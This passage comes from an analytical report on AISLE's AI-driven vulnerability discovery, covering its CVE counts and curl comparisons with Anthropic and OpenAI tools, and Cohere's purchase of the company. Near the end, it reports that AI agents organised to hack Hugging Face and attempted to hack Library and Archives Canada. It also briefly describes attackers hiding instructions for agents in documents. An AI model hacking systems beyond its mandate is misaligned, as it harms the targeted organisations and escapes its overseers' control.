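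The OpenBSD flaw remains the weak point in AISLE's case. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to test them), points out that Fort's second post does not report finding it again. Vidoc Security, another security company, tested larger public models in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, but only Opus reproduced the OpenBSD one. The choice of model therefore still seems to matter a good deal for subtler flaws.

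In their Snyk study, Tal and colleagues found that both the model and its instructions affected the results. Under the same system, Opus 5 found 14 flaws that the smaller Sonnet 5 missed, and missed only two that Sonnet found. Claude Code's built-in review instructions restrict reporting of certain classes of flaw. When the researchers replaced those instructions, Opus went from finding nine of the 20 flaws in those classes to finding 16.

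Fort has since relied more on AISLE's record in real software. He wrote that after Anthropic had finished with FreeBSD, AISLE's full system found three more vulnerabilities there that received their own CVEs, matching Anthropic's public total for the same period. He did not say AISLE could match Mythos at building attacks. These finds answer the objection about preselected code better than the small-model tests do, because nobody knew where the flaws were. But they can't show how much of the credit belongs to the system rather than the models, because AISLE has not said which models it used.

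## What stands behind the count of more than 500 vulnerabilities?

On 14 October 2026, the day before Cohere announced the letter of intent, AISLE said it had found more than 500 "validated CVEs" in over 100 codebases. The company keeps a public list of them with their CVE identifiers, so anyone can look up the official records. The total is fairly reliable, but it is a poor measure of how much danger AISLE has removed.

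### How the total grew

AISLE has published running totals in two places: its list of discoveries and AISLE's *CVE Hub*, a searchable database of vulnerabilities.

| Date (2026) | CVEs | High or critical | Projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 205 | Not given | Not given | AISLE, CVE Hub |
| 11 June | 231 | 94 | 57 | AISLE, list |
| 7 July | 261 | 115 | 67 | AISLE, list |
| Early September | 381 | 186 | 105 | AISLE, list |
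| End of October | About 520 | Unknown | Unknown | Estimate from monthly figures |
| 10 November | About 660 | Unknown | Unknown | Estimate from monthly figures |

The last two rows are estimates because by 10 November AISLE had replaced the running total with monthly figures: 66 CVEs in September, 87 in October and 142 in the first ten days of November. The estimates add these figures to the early September total and subtract the dozen or so September entries that total probably already included.

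The October claim therefore looks right, or at most slightly early. To pass 500 by 14 October, AISLE would have needed about 70 of that month's 87 entries to be public already. It may also have counted identifiers that a numbering authority had reserved but not yet published.

The vulnerabilities are concentrated in a few of the "over 100 codebases". From June to 10 November, AISLE listed 429 CVEs, and 143 of them, a third, were in the video software FFmpeg. Another 30 were in curl, 26 in sssd (which handles logins on Linux computers), 17 in the network analyser Wireshark and 11 in the login system krb5. Most of the other projects had a few each.

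### OpenSSL: 12 out of 12

AISLE's best-documented finds are in OpenSSL, the encryption library. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) credits AISLE's researchers with reporting all 12. Tomas Mraz is chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, so the credit comes from the software's maintainers. The table gives OpenSSL's ratings, which use "moderate" where CVSS uses "medium".

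| CVE | Rating | What could go wrong | Did AISLE write the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | High | A malformed encrypted message crashes a program or possibly runs an attacker's code | No |
| CVE-2025-11187 | Moderate | A malformed key file does the same | No |
| CVE-2025-15468 | Low | A program using the QUIC network protocol crashes | Yes |
| CVE-2025-15469 | Low | A command-line tool signs only the first 16 MB of a larger file | No |
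| CVE-2025-66199 | Low | A connection takes up about 22 MB of memory | Yes |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Low | A rarely used output filter corrupts memory | Jointly |
| CVE-2025-69418 | Low | The last few bytes of a message stay unencrypted in an unusual setup | Yes |
| CVE-2025-69419 | Low | A malformed key file makes a program write one byte in the wrong place | No |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Low | A malformed timestamp crashes a program | No |
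| CVE-2025-69421 | Low | A malformed key file crashes a program | Yes |
| CVE-2026-22795 | Low | A malformed key file crashes a program | No |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Low | A malformed signature in an older format crashes a program | No |

An attacker needs no valid key to trigger the high-rated flaw. NIST, the US agency behind NVD, rated it critical, with a score of 9.8. On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of the company Pengutronix told OpenSSL that the flaw also affected a second type of message, which AISLE had not reported, and OpenSSL updated its advisory.

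Much of the publicity concerned the age of the flaws. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) includes a passage that dates three of them to between 1998 and 2000 and traces one to SSLeay, the library that OpenSSL grew out of. But according to Mraz's advisory, the flaw rated high affects only version 3.0, released in 2021, and later versions, and the one rated moderate affects only version 3.4 and later. The decades-old flaws were therefore all among the ten rated low.

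The advisory names four AISLE researchers but does not describe how they found the flaws. AISLE (2026) states in a press release that AI discovered all 12 and the research team validated them. The advisory also credits Hamza, of Metadust, who independently reported the moderate flaw on 14 October 2025, about a month after AISLE did.

Finding all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in one release is impressive, since experts have examined the software for decades. But AISLE sent its reports over four months, from September to January, and its share of the findings depends partly on who else was looking and on which fixes OpenSSL grouped together. AISLE found five of the seven vulnerabilities fixed in OpenSSL's April release, bringing its OpenSSL total to 20.

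The CVE count also leaves out six more OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found. They never received CVEs because the maintainers fixed them before the faulty code reached a release.

### OpenEMR: were there 38 critical flaws?

In April 2026, AISLE announced that it had found "38 critical" vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, free medical records software that AISLE said 100,000 healthcare providers use. On the standard severity scale, a critical vulnerability scores at least 9.0. Two of the OpenEMR vulnerabilities scored 10.0, the maximum, but many of the others scored much lower.

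AISLE's own lists include at least five OpenEMR flaws, published in February and March, that scored between 4.3 and 7.7. Their dates suggest that they were among the 38. If so, the headline is wrong, because those scores are too low to count as critical on the standard scale. "38 vulnerabilities, some of them critical" would have been fair.

The flaw that scored 4.3 closely resembles the recipe leak in Potluck. Staff with an account but no billing permission could open insurance claim information, such as claim numbers and payer names. That is a privacy problem in a clinic, but calling it critical puts it in the same category as flaws that could expose every patient's records.

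### FFmpeg and the November jump

FFmpeg is free software that plays and converts video, and large video services rely on it. AISLE counted 21 valid problems in its first batch of FFmpeg findings, published in early August, but only six became CVEs, so a count of findings can be much higher than a count of CVEs. On 27 August, AISLE reported six more flaws, all rated high or critical. A security notice from Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, covered several of that month's flaws. The notice, reproduced by GCVE, is some outside evidence that the flaws mattered to users.

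In the first ten days of November, AISLE listed 125 more CVEs in FFmpeg, nearly a fifth of AISLE's estimated total. None was critical, 34 were high severity, 87 medium and four low. In this batch, 27% were high or critical, compared with 49% of AISLE's whole list in early September.

Many of the November flaws are variations on a few mistakes. In 26 of the 125, FFmpeg uses part of memory before filling it, so leftover data can end up in the output. Several others affect only 32-bit versions of the software or particular hardware. Each flaw needs its own fix, so listing them separately is defensible. But a researcher who finds one mistake can search for the same mistake elsewhere, so finding the later ones is probably less of an achievement than finding the first.

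### Who decides what counts as a CVE?

For most of AISLE's record, someone other than AISLE decided what counted as a vulnerability. Projects such as OpenSSL and curl assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in their own software. For other projects, an outside authority assigns the numbers. In May, AISLE's CVE Hub listed Red Hat, GitHub and Oracle among the assigners.

Since 26 August, AISLE has been able to assign CVE numbers to some of the vulnerabilities it finds. It has not announced how many it has assigned. The total is at most about 295, the number of CVEs on its list from September to 10 November, and it must be lower because 24 of those were in curl, which assigns its own.

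The FFmpeg batch is the obvious place to look for CVE numbers that AISLE assigned to its own finds. Outside organisations have numbered FFmpeg flaws before. The security company VulnCheck supplied NIST's *CVE-2026-66037* (2026), and Red Hat assigned the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-6385* (2026). Of AISLE's 125 November finds, 101 have consecutive numbers, from CVE-2026-125170 to CVE-2026-125270, so a single authority probably numbered them together. That authority could equally have been AISLE or one of the outside organisations. AISLE could easily show which by adding an "assigner" column to its list, like the one in its CVE Hub.

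Who assigns the CVE numbers matters because AISLE benefits from a higher count. If AISLE assigns them to its own discoveries, it is the first to judge whether a bug is a vulnerability. Maintainers can still object. MITRE, the US nonprofit that handles much of the CVE Program's daily work, notes that suppliers more often dispute a CVE after publication than before. A merged fix is good evidence that the maintainers saw a real bug, although they might not have called it a security flaw.

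### Why equal counts can mean unequal risk

Suppose two researchers have ten CVEs each. Each of the first researcher's flaws can crash a program that 1,000 organisations use. In a year, attackers exploit each flaw at 1% of those organisations, and each organisation they crash loses an hour of work. The expected loss is 10 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100 hours.

The second researcher has nine flaws like these, plus one that lets attackers steal passwords from a program that 100,000 organisations use. If attackers again succeed at 1% of the organisations, and each theft takes 100 hours to clean up, that one flaw leads to 100,000 × 0.01 × 100 = 100,000 hours of work. The second researcher's flaws account for about 1,000 times as many hours in total as the first researcher's, but both researchers can advertise ten CVEs.

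Severity ratings capture some of this difference, since stealing passwords is worse than causing a crash. But a basic CVSS score does not depend on how many organisations use a program, and experts can rate the same flaw very differently. In April, OpenSSL rated one of AISLE's finds, CVE-2026-28386, as low because it could occur only under narrow conditions. AISLE says NVD scored it 9.1, or critical. In early September, AISLE's list showed a score of 7.5, or high.

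The score also depends on the version of CVSS. AISLE's *CVE-2026-64834* lists an endless loop in FFmpeg at 8.7 on version 4.0 and 7.5 on version 3.1. AISLE's *CVE-2026-64835* lists scores of 8.7 and 8.8, respectively. The company's main list used the higher score in both cases, but the OpenSSL example shows that AISLE doesn't always pick the highest score available. Some entries are confusing. In May, for example, the CVE Hub gave a flaw in the MySQL database a score of 9.9 but labeled it "medium".

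### How much has the total number of CVEs grown?

Finding 500 CVEs used to be rarer. GitHub (2023) treated the same number as a milestone for its Security Lab, which looks for flaws in open-source software. AISLE reached it in a little over a year, but by then others were also finding more vulnerabilities than before.

*Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from the AI research group Epoch AI, lists 4,235 new CVEs in October 2025 and 17,004 in October 2026, four times as many. About 106,000 were published worldwide from September 2025 to October 2026, so AISLE's count of more than 500 is around 0.5% of the total. That is a lot for a company of about 50 people, but others account for nearly all of the growth.

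| Month (2026) | AISLE's CVEs | All CVEs | AISLE's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 43 | 9,757 | 0.4% |
| August | 71 | 12,252 | 0.6% |
| September | 66 | 14,924 | 0.4% |
| October | 87 | 17,004 | 0.5% |

AISLE's monthly CVE count doubled between July and October, but its share of all published CVEs barely changed. The FFmpeg batch raised that share in November. AISLE's 142 CVEs by November 10 were already about 1.2% of all those published that month by the 21st.

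The severity of AISLE's finds was also close to average. In early September, 49% of its CVEs were rated high or critical, the same share as among all CVEs from September 2025 to August 2026 in Epoch AI's data. The comparison is rough because AISLE and Epoch AI may choose different scores for the same flaw. AISLE also looks mainly at heavily examined software, where high-severity flaws are probably harder to find than in obscure programs. Still, the ratings alone give little reason to think that a typical AISLE CVE is more serious than other CVEs.

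Reporting practices differ widely, as Epoch AI notes, so more CVEs don't necessarily mean that software is getting worse. For example, the Linux project began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes after it gained the authority to do so in 2024. AI tools probably caused much of the sharp rise in 2026, which coincided with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. By 22 May, Anthropic was claiming that Mythos had helped identify more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, many times AISLE's total, though not all of them were public.

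The CVE numbering system was fragile before this surge. CyberScoop's *NATO and an AI startup can now name and track software vulnerabilities* reports that the CVE Program nearly shut down in April 2025 before a last-minute contract extension saved it. Several competing databases have appeared since.

### The work for maintainers

A maintainer has to check every report, even a correct one. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that an "avalanche" of vulnerability reports had overloaded the project's main maintainers. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that they could rest.

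Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help to assess and fix them. These flaws make up more than 90% of the reports curl has received in recent years. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users receive the fix.

Stenberg can't ignore the smallest bugs, because a researcher can appeal if curl refuses to issue a CVE. In February, one researcher appealed over a bug that required an oddly formed web address and several other unlikely conditions. MITRE asked curl three times, in February, May and June, to explain its decision, and then agreed that the bug did not deserve a CVE. Stenberg says many recent AI-assisted reports similarly describe strange combinations of settings that produce an unexpected result but that nobody is likely to use.

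Publishing a CVE also creates work for users. Stenberg estimates that curl's library has about 30 billion installations, and each new CVE leads security teams around the world to check whether they need an update. For a very minor flaw, those checks may be a greater burden than the flaw itself.

Stenberg's complaint is about the total volume of reports, not about AISLE in particular. In May, he credited AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he urged other projects to use such tools. Mraz also praised the quality of AISLE's OpenSSL reports, in a statement that AISLE published.

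A report that comes with a test and a patch saves maintainers some time. In OpenSSL's January release, AISLE wrote or co-wrote five of the 12 fixes. Other developers wrote the remaining seven, including those for the two most serious flaws.

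## Did AISLE outperform Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools on curl?

AISLE found more vulnerabilities in curl than Anthropic's or OpenAI's tools are known to have found. The three curl releases between June and October 2026 fixed 52 CVEs, and AISLE reported 30 of them. But Anthropic found the most serious one, and nobody has published a test of the tools on equal terms. AISLE's best-known claim to have outperformed the other tools, that it won "six to zero", covers only a few days in August.

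### Why curl is a hard test

curl is free software for moving data to and from internet addresses. Developers can type it as a command, for example to download a file, or build its library, libcurl, into their own products. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, so most people use it without knowing.

Many people have already searched curl's code for mistakes, and its developers have run fuzzing tools on it for years. They have also written and rewritten the average line about four times. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, put the code's size at 176,000 lines.

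AI tools had also checked curl's code before 2026. Stenberg (2025) wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* in October 2025 that the maintainers had worked through 809 possible problems from AISLE and a rival, ZeroPath, and that about 15% were real. AISLE (2026) counts 29 valid findings of its own from that period: 24 code changes and five CVEs. The curl project has used AISLE's tool since February 2026.

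Every fix leaves fewer flaws for the next tool to find. According to Stenberg, AI tools still find some because they can compare the code with the comments that describe it, or with the internet protocols it is supposed to follow. He had not seen an AI tool report a new kind of flaw, only new instances of familiar kinds.

### May and June

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it offered some open-source projects access to the model. Stenberg accepted the offer but never received access. Instead, someone who already had access, whom Stenberg chose not to name, ran Mythos on curl and sent a report on 6 May.

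The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about 20 less serious bugs, with hardly any false positives.

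Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than the earlier AI tools had. He acknowledged that those tools had gone first, when more bugs remained and they were easier to find, and that Mythos might do better on other software. SecurityWeek reported that outside experts disagreed about whether the result reflected the model's limits or curl's unusually good security.

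On 24 June 2026, curl released version 8.21.0, which fixed 18 CVEs, a record for the project. Stenberg confirmed in his newsletter of 26 June that AISLE had reported six of them. According to AISLE (2026), the AI security company with the next most reported three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reported one each.

One of AISLE's six findings was the oldest vulnerability anyone had reported in curl, dating from March 2001. libcurl keeps connections open for reuse, and it could reuse one even after a program had changed the certificate settings that identify it to the server. The maintainers rated this flaw low severity and another of the six, a memory error in a login feature, medium.

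AISLE's June tally probably undercounts the vulnerabilities found with the other companies' models. The vulnerability records that curl (2026) publishes list one finder as "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)", but give only a name or nickname for several others. Stenberg later wrote that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Some of the finders listed only by a name or nickname may well have used Claude or GPT models without saying so.

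Nesbitt's flaw is probably the one Stenberg described in May, since he had planned to publish it with the June release. If so, Mythos had one known CVE in curl by the end of June, not two.

### August: "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29"

The curl project took a break from vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg's August newsletters (2026) mention seven reports in the first week of August, one of which proved to be a real vulnerability, and no new confirmed vulnerabilities in the second.

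On 24 August, Stenberg wrote on the social network Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending for the next release. He added that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, "shows an empty list". ZeroPath had nothing either. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE then ran its own system on curl. The next day, Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29".

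The 29 were reports that the maintainers had not finished checking. Six became CVEs, one was a false positive, and AISLE describes the remaining 22 as valid low-level bugs. Stenberg (2026) announced ten CVEs, including AISLE's six, when curl 8.22.0 came out on 2 September.

The maintainers rated all six flaws low severity. One was another connection mix-up, in which libcurl could reuse a secure connection even after a program had changed whether to trust the operating system's list of certificate authorities (curl, 2026). Fort acknowledged that such flaws tend to need unusual settings, which limits the harm they can do.

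The dates in AISLE's account aren't quite consistent. Fort writes that the six CVEs came from the 29 reports, but he dates the reports for two of those CVEs to 26 August and for a third to 27 August, after Stenberg had posted the score. AISLE may have sent curl a list of 29 findings first and formally filed some of them later. If it didn't, only three of the original 29 became CVEs that week.

Six may also undercount AISLE's August work. The maintainers stopped assessing reports a few days before the release to prepare it. In his newsletter of 5 September 2026, Stenberg wrote that a long queue remained, that most of it came from "our friends at Aisle", and that the team already knew some of those reports were real vulnerabilities.

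Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg's post that he was "seeing the same for Linux as well". He added, "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow". Kroah-Hartman sees many bug reports and had no obvious reason to flatter AISLE, so his remark is some evidence that AISLE's August result was not unique to curl. But he was replying casually, gave no numbers, and didn't specify which other tools he had in mind.

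### Was the August comparison fair?

Fort argued, with some good reasons, that the test was unusually clean. Stenberg had published the zero result before AISLE filed its reports, so AISLE could not have picked a flattering baseline afterwards. Nobody knew beforehand whether there were any flaws, or where they were. The maintainers, rather than AISLE, decided which reports were real and which deserved a CVE.

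The maintainers used AISLE's tool, and Stenberg had publicly praised the company, but there is little sign that this affected their decisions. They gave AISLE's six CVEs the lowest possible rating and declined to treat most of its other reports as vulnerabilities.

The bigger problem is that a tool can find nothing because curl's developers have already fixed the flaws it found earlier. Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026 lists Codex Security and ZeroPath among the tools the developers were using themselves. They had been fixing what those tools found for months, and they had also fixed the flaws from the May Mythos report.

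For example, suppose that Potluck, the imaginary recipe program, has ten flaws. Two scanners can each find seven, including five that both can find. The volunteers run the first scanner, fix the seven flaws it finds and run it again, and it finds nothing. Then they run the second scanner, which finds the two flaws that only it can detect. The second scanner now leads two to zero, even though the scanners are equally good.

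AISLE can partly answer this objection, because curl had also fixed the flaws that AISLE found in 2025 and in June. Its system was searching code it had already searched, and it still produced 29 reports. Most likely, AISLE had improved its system since the spring or searched much harder this time. Either would be to its credit, but only an improved system would show that it had a better tool.

Fort's post does not show which it was, because he gives no running time, cost or settings for any of the tools. AISLE wrote in June that its system could outperform leading models "at a fraction of the cost", but it published no costs for the curl work. AISLE also had a team of specialists checking its findings, and it is unclear whether anyone put similar effort into the Mythos and Codex Security scans that Stenberg wrote about.

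The timing is a smaller weakness. AISLE filed three of the six successful reports on 24 August, the same day as Stenberg's post, so if it started only after reading the post, it finished part of the work within hours. An automated system could plausibly do that, but only AISLE knows when the run began. AISLE would also have had little reason to publicise the comparison if its search had found nothing.

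Most of this account comes from AISLE, including the screenshots of Stenberg's and Kroah-Hartman's posts. AISLE's customer story wrongly dates the May Mythos scan to June, but curl's own records support the main facts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have replied publicly to the August comparison.

Fort presented the result as support for "System over Model". As with its FreeBSD finds, AISLE hasn't disclosed which models it used. If they included one of Anthropic's, Anthropic would deserve part of the credit for the six CVEs.

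### October: the most flaws and the worst one

AISLE's strongest result on curl came on 14 October, when curl 8.23.0 fixed 24 CVEs, 18 of which AISLE had reported. Stenberg had asked the company for a comprehensive security review. AISLE announced that it had reported 75% of the CVEs fixed in the release.

AISLE also says the review produced 24 CVEs in all, which is a separate count from the 24 mentioned earlier. These are probably the 18 fixed in October and the six fixed in September, which would mean the review started with the August scan.

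| curl release (2026) | CVEs fixed | Reported by AISLE | Known finds with Anthropic's tools | Known finds with OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0, 24 June | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.22.0, 2 September | 10 | 6 | None known | None known |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 24 | 18 | At least 2 | None known |

Stenberg wrote in November that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026. AISLE's 30 are at least 37% of that total.

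But the claim that Anthropic "found nothing" does not hold for October. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that Stenberg called one of the worst in curl in a long time (*curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts). Tong found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. A malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. The maintainers rated the flaw high rather than critical because this required so many unlikely conditions that a crash was more likely.

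The week before the release, Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the project had issued only two high ratings since 2021. The maintainers confirmed Tong's report within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. Stenberg described the other 21 flaws then waiting for a fix as less serious. In its published records for the release, curl (2026) rated at least six of AISLE's finds low, along with a second find from Anthropic, credited to "Luna with Claude".

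The serious flaw was probably already in the code when AISLE scanned it in August, since Tong reported it only three weeks later. AISLE therefore seems to have missed the most dangerous of the release's 24 vulnerabilities, though it found three quarters of the others. Anthropic's tools found that flaw, but one flaw is too few to show that they are better at finding serious problems.

The October totals also reflect unequal effort. AISLE was carrying out a full review at Stenberg's request, while curl did not enrol in OSS Scanner until the end of the month.

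### November: 45 reports from Anthropic

On 5 November, curl received its first batch of findings from OSS Scanner, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was wrong and suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described.

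| Scan (2026) | Findings | Became or will become CVEs | Ordinary bugs | Not a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 | 3 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 (21%) | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 | 4 |

AISLE has the best record in this table, but the rows are not strictly comparable. AISLE supplied its own figures and may not have presented all 29 findings as vulnerabilities. By November, curl's maintainers had also become stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of OSS Scanner's 36 bugs might have received CVEs in August. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

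The November batch shows how much these comparisons depend on which tool runs last. Weeks after AISLE's comprehensive review, Anthropic's scanner found five more vulnerabilities and dozens of real bugs. A few may have been introduced after that review, since curl's code changes every day. Even so, a headline saying that Anthropic found what AISLE had missed would have been about as fair as AISLE's headline in August.

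Stenberg was not especially pleased with this success. Eleven of the reported bugs still needed fixing when he wrote about them, and most had never been encountered by users. He said curl might reconsider taking part in Anthropic's program if the findings stayed so trivial.

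## Why did Cohere want AISLE?

Cohere gave three main reasons for buying AISLE. It wanted to sell security tools to customers who can't send their code to an outside company, to use security problems to test and improve its models, and to protect AI systems, including its own. The first reason is the strongest because AISLE already had a suitable product. The other two depend on work that had barely begun by December 2026.

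### Security tools inside the customer's network

In its October announcement, Cohere wrote that companies and governments want AI they can run in a private cloud, on their own premises or on air-gapped networks. AISLE's Snapshot had offered vulnerability scanning in all three settings since June.

Snapshot is a one-off audit. According to AISLE, its staff help the customer set up an isolated environment inside the customer's network, with a connection to a language model. AISLE's agents then find, check and rank flaws there, using code analysis and fuzzing. When the audit ends, AISLE removes its software and the customer keeps the data.

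In the launch release, AISLE (2026) promised that source code and security data would never leave the customer's control. The security data may be more sensitive than the code. A thief could learn from a bank's source code how its payment system works, but would still have to find the unfixed flaws that the security data lists.

How much code stays in-house depends on which model the customer uses. A customer can run AISLE's tuned models on its own hardware, so no code has to leave the customer's systems. It can also connect Snapshot to an AI service it already uses. If that service runs in another company's cloud, the code goes there, although the customer has already decided to trust that company.

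Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang argued for this kind of product in a post on X that McLauchlan quoted. He wrote that many defenders must choose between securing their systems and exposing their intellectual property and telemetry (data about how their systems behave) to a provider that does "zero data-retention" only "performatively". Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to keep what a customer sends.

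Zhang named no provider in the quoted passage and gave no example of a broken promise, so his accusation deserves little weight. But his argument doesn't depend on it, because customers who can't inspect a provider's servers have to trust its promise, while a customer with an air-gapped network can check for itself that nothing left the network.

AISLE also advertises zero data retention in its listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Each customer who buys through the marketplace runs a private instance of AISLE's platform, and the code stays in the customer's environment, so customers rely less on AISLE to keep that promise.

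Snapshot finds and ranks flaws, but the customer or AISLE's full platform must fix them. It also checks the code only once, while most companies change their code every day. Cohere says it wants to make finding and fixing flaws "a continuous, scalable capability", which would require something closer to a permanent installation.

AISLE's performance claims for Snapshot are hard to check. The company says Snapshot scans at least a million lines of code an hour, a rate that would cover the FreeBSD kernel in under eight hours. It also claims about ten times the cost efficiency of models such as Mythos, but doesn't explain how it measured this. If it measured cost per line scanned, a cheap scan that missed most flaws would look efficient.

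The launch release also cites a vulnerability-detection ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, in which AISLE placed first for the number of CVEs found, the range of weakness types, and coverage of MITRE's top 25 weaknesses. Those results reflect what AISLE's researchers had found in public software, so they don't show how well Snapshot works on a disconnected network with smaller models.

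Cohere could probably have sold AISLE's product, Snapshot, through a partnership like the one it has with HiddenLayer, another security company. But owning AISLE gives Cohere control of the product, keeps it from rivals, and makes it much easier to combine the two companies' research.

### Using flaws to test and improve models

Cohere wrote that "difficult, verifiable security problems" could help it evaluate and improve future models. People can disagree about whether a model's email is any good, but a tester can verify a security flaw that the model reports. For example, if a model reports that Potluck's search page leaks the titles of private recipes, a tester can search for "soup" to see whether the treasurer's recipe appears, then repeat the search after a fix.

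Developers can test a model on such problems by giving it code with a known flaw and counting how often it finds the flaw. They can also train a model on them by rewarding answers that pass the check. In both cases, the result depends less on a person's opinion of how convincing the answer sounds.

AISLE gives Cohere a supply of these problems. It has records of hundreds of confirmed flaws, many with fixes, and presumably far more reports that turned out to be wrong. New flaws are especially useful for testing models, because older ones may be in a model's training data, and the model could then reproduce the answer without working it out.

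But these checks can't reliably grade every answer. A test can confirm that a flaw exists, but it can't easily confirm that a program has no others, so it's hard to grade a model that answers "this code is safe". Some answers also depend on a maintainer's judgement. After curl's maintainers became stricter, a report that would have been right in August could be wrong in November.

Privacy also limits the supply of training material. AISLE tells AWS customers that it never uses their code for training, and breaking that promise would undermine Cohere's sales pitch. If Cohere keeps it, most of the training material will have to come from open-source software, so Cohere can't count on learning much from the private code its security customers care about most.

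The founders also seem to have valued the research link. According to Brejlová, Vlcek said at the closing that Fort would move "even closer" to the most advanced AI models. This is somewhat at odds with Fort's "System over Model" thesis. Cohere took a middle position in its announcement, writing that the model and the system "can reinforce each other". That is plausible, but neither company has published an experiment in which a Cohere model improved AISLE's results or AISLE's system improved a Cohere model's.

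### Protecting Cohere and its customers' agents

Cohere also expects AISLE's technology to improve the monitoring of AI agents and the protection of sensitive data. An agent on North, Cohere's main platform, may be able to read a company's files, search its email and start tasks in other programs. An attacker who takes control of the agent may gain the same access.

AISLE's scanner can address part of this risk by looking for flaws in the code of North and in the programs that connect it to a customer's systems. But an attacker can also hide instructions for an agent in a document. A code scanner could find nothing wrong in that case, because the code may be working as its developers intended. HiddenLayer's product, which monitors agents, models and prompts while they run, is better suited to that problem.

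Some of AISLE's recent work is more directly relevant to AI systems. In July, it reported a flaw in three code editors, Cursor, VS Code and Google Antigravity, that could let an attacker run code on a developer's computer after one click. In October, it added a "firewall" that checks outside software packages. AISLE says the firewall found code for stealing passwords and keys in a new release of LiteLLM, a package that developers use to connect programs to AI models. It says the firewall found this code three minutes after the release was published on 21 October.

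Cohere had started adding security features before it announced the deal. On 5 October, ten days before the letter of intent became public, MobileSyrup's *Cohere rolls out Enterprise AI platform North 2* (2026) covered new cybersecurity and automation features in the platform.

Cohere may also have needed to improve its own security. It introduced Baloo as its first chief information security officer seven years after it was founded. Someone else had presumably been doing parts of the job under another title, but a company that sells to banks and defence ministries can expect them to ask who is in charge of security.

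### What cubic adds

Cubic, the London company whose purchase Cohere announced on 13 November, reviews code at an earlier stage. When a programmer proposes a change, cubic's AI comments on it before the change becomes part of the program. If one of Potluck's volunteers had submitted the leaky search page, cubic might have flagged the missing permission check before any member could use the page.

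Scott reported that Cohere plans to use cubic's team and software to help its own engineers spot vulnerabilities and work faster, and to form what it calls a "secure coding vertical". That makes cubic partly an internal tool, at least at first.

AISLE's product overlaps with cubic. Vercel, which offers cubic on its marketplace, says cubic also searches existing code for vulnerabilities, runs thousands of agents and applies fixes automatically. AISLE advertises nearly the same features. Cohere hasn't said whether it will merge the products or keep both.

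Cubic's published accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic's customer story *cubic ships code 60x faster with Claude* says 98% of cubic's comments receive positive feedback. In *cubic 2.0*, cubic co-founder Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) gave an upvote ratio of 1.47, up from 1.05 three months earlier. If that means 1.47 upvotes for each downvote, only about 60% of the votes were positive. Sanglé-Ferrière also wrote that programmers acted on 60% of cubic's comments, up from 20%. This is probably the most useful figure, since people can upvote a comment and then ignore it.

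### Demand in autumn 2026

Cohere bought AISLE while AI companies were reporting attacks by their own systems. OpenAI revealed that its agents had organised to hack the model host Hugging Face. Anthropic and Google then disclosed hacking incidents, and the Canadian government reported that an AI agent had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada. McLauchlan wrote that these events had made AI security threats more urgent for governments and companies.

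The incidents helped Cohere's sales pitch by giving customers a reason to spend more on security and making some of them wary of Cohere's largest rivals. They aren't evidence that Cohere's own agents are safer.

Criminals were using AI more as well. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new type of attack. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

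That finding supports the case for only part of AISLE's business. If most attackers use familiar methods, many organisations would gain more from installing existing updates promptly than from finding zero-days in their own code. AISLE's work on fixing flaws faster meets that need better than its discovery of new ones. The report also came out after the purchase closed, so it is evidence of demand but not of Cohere's reasons for buying.

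### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer defenders

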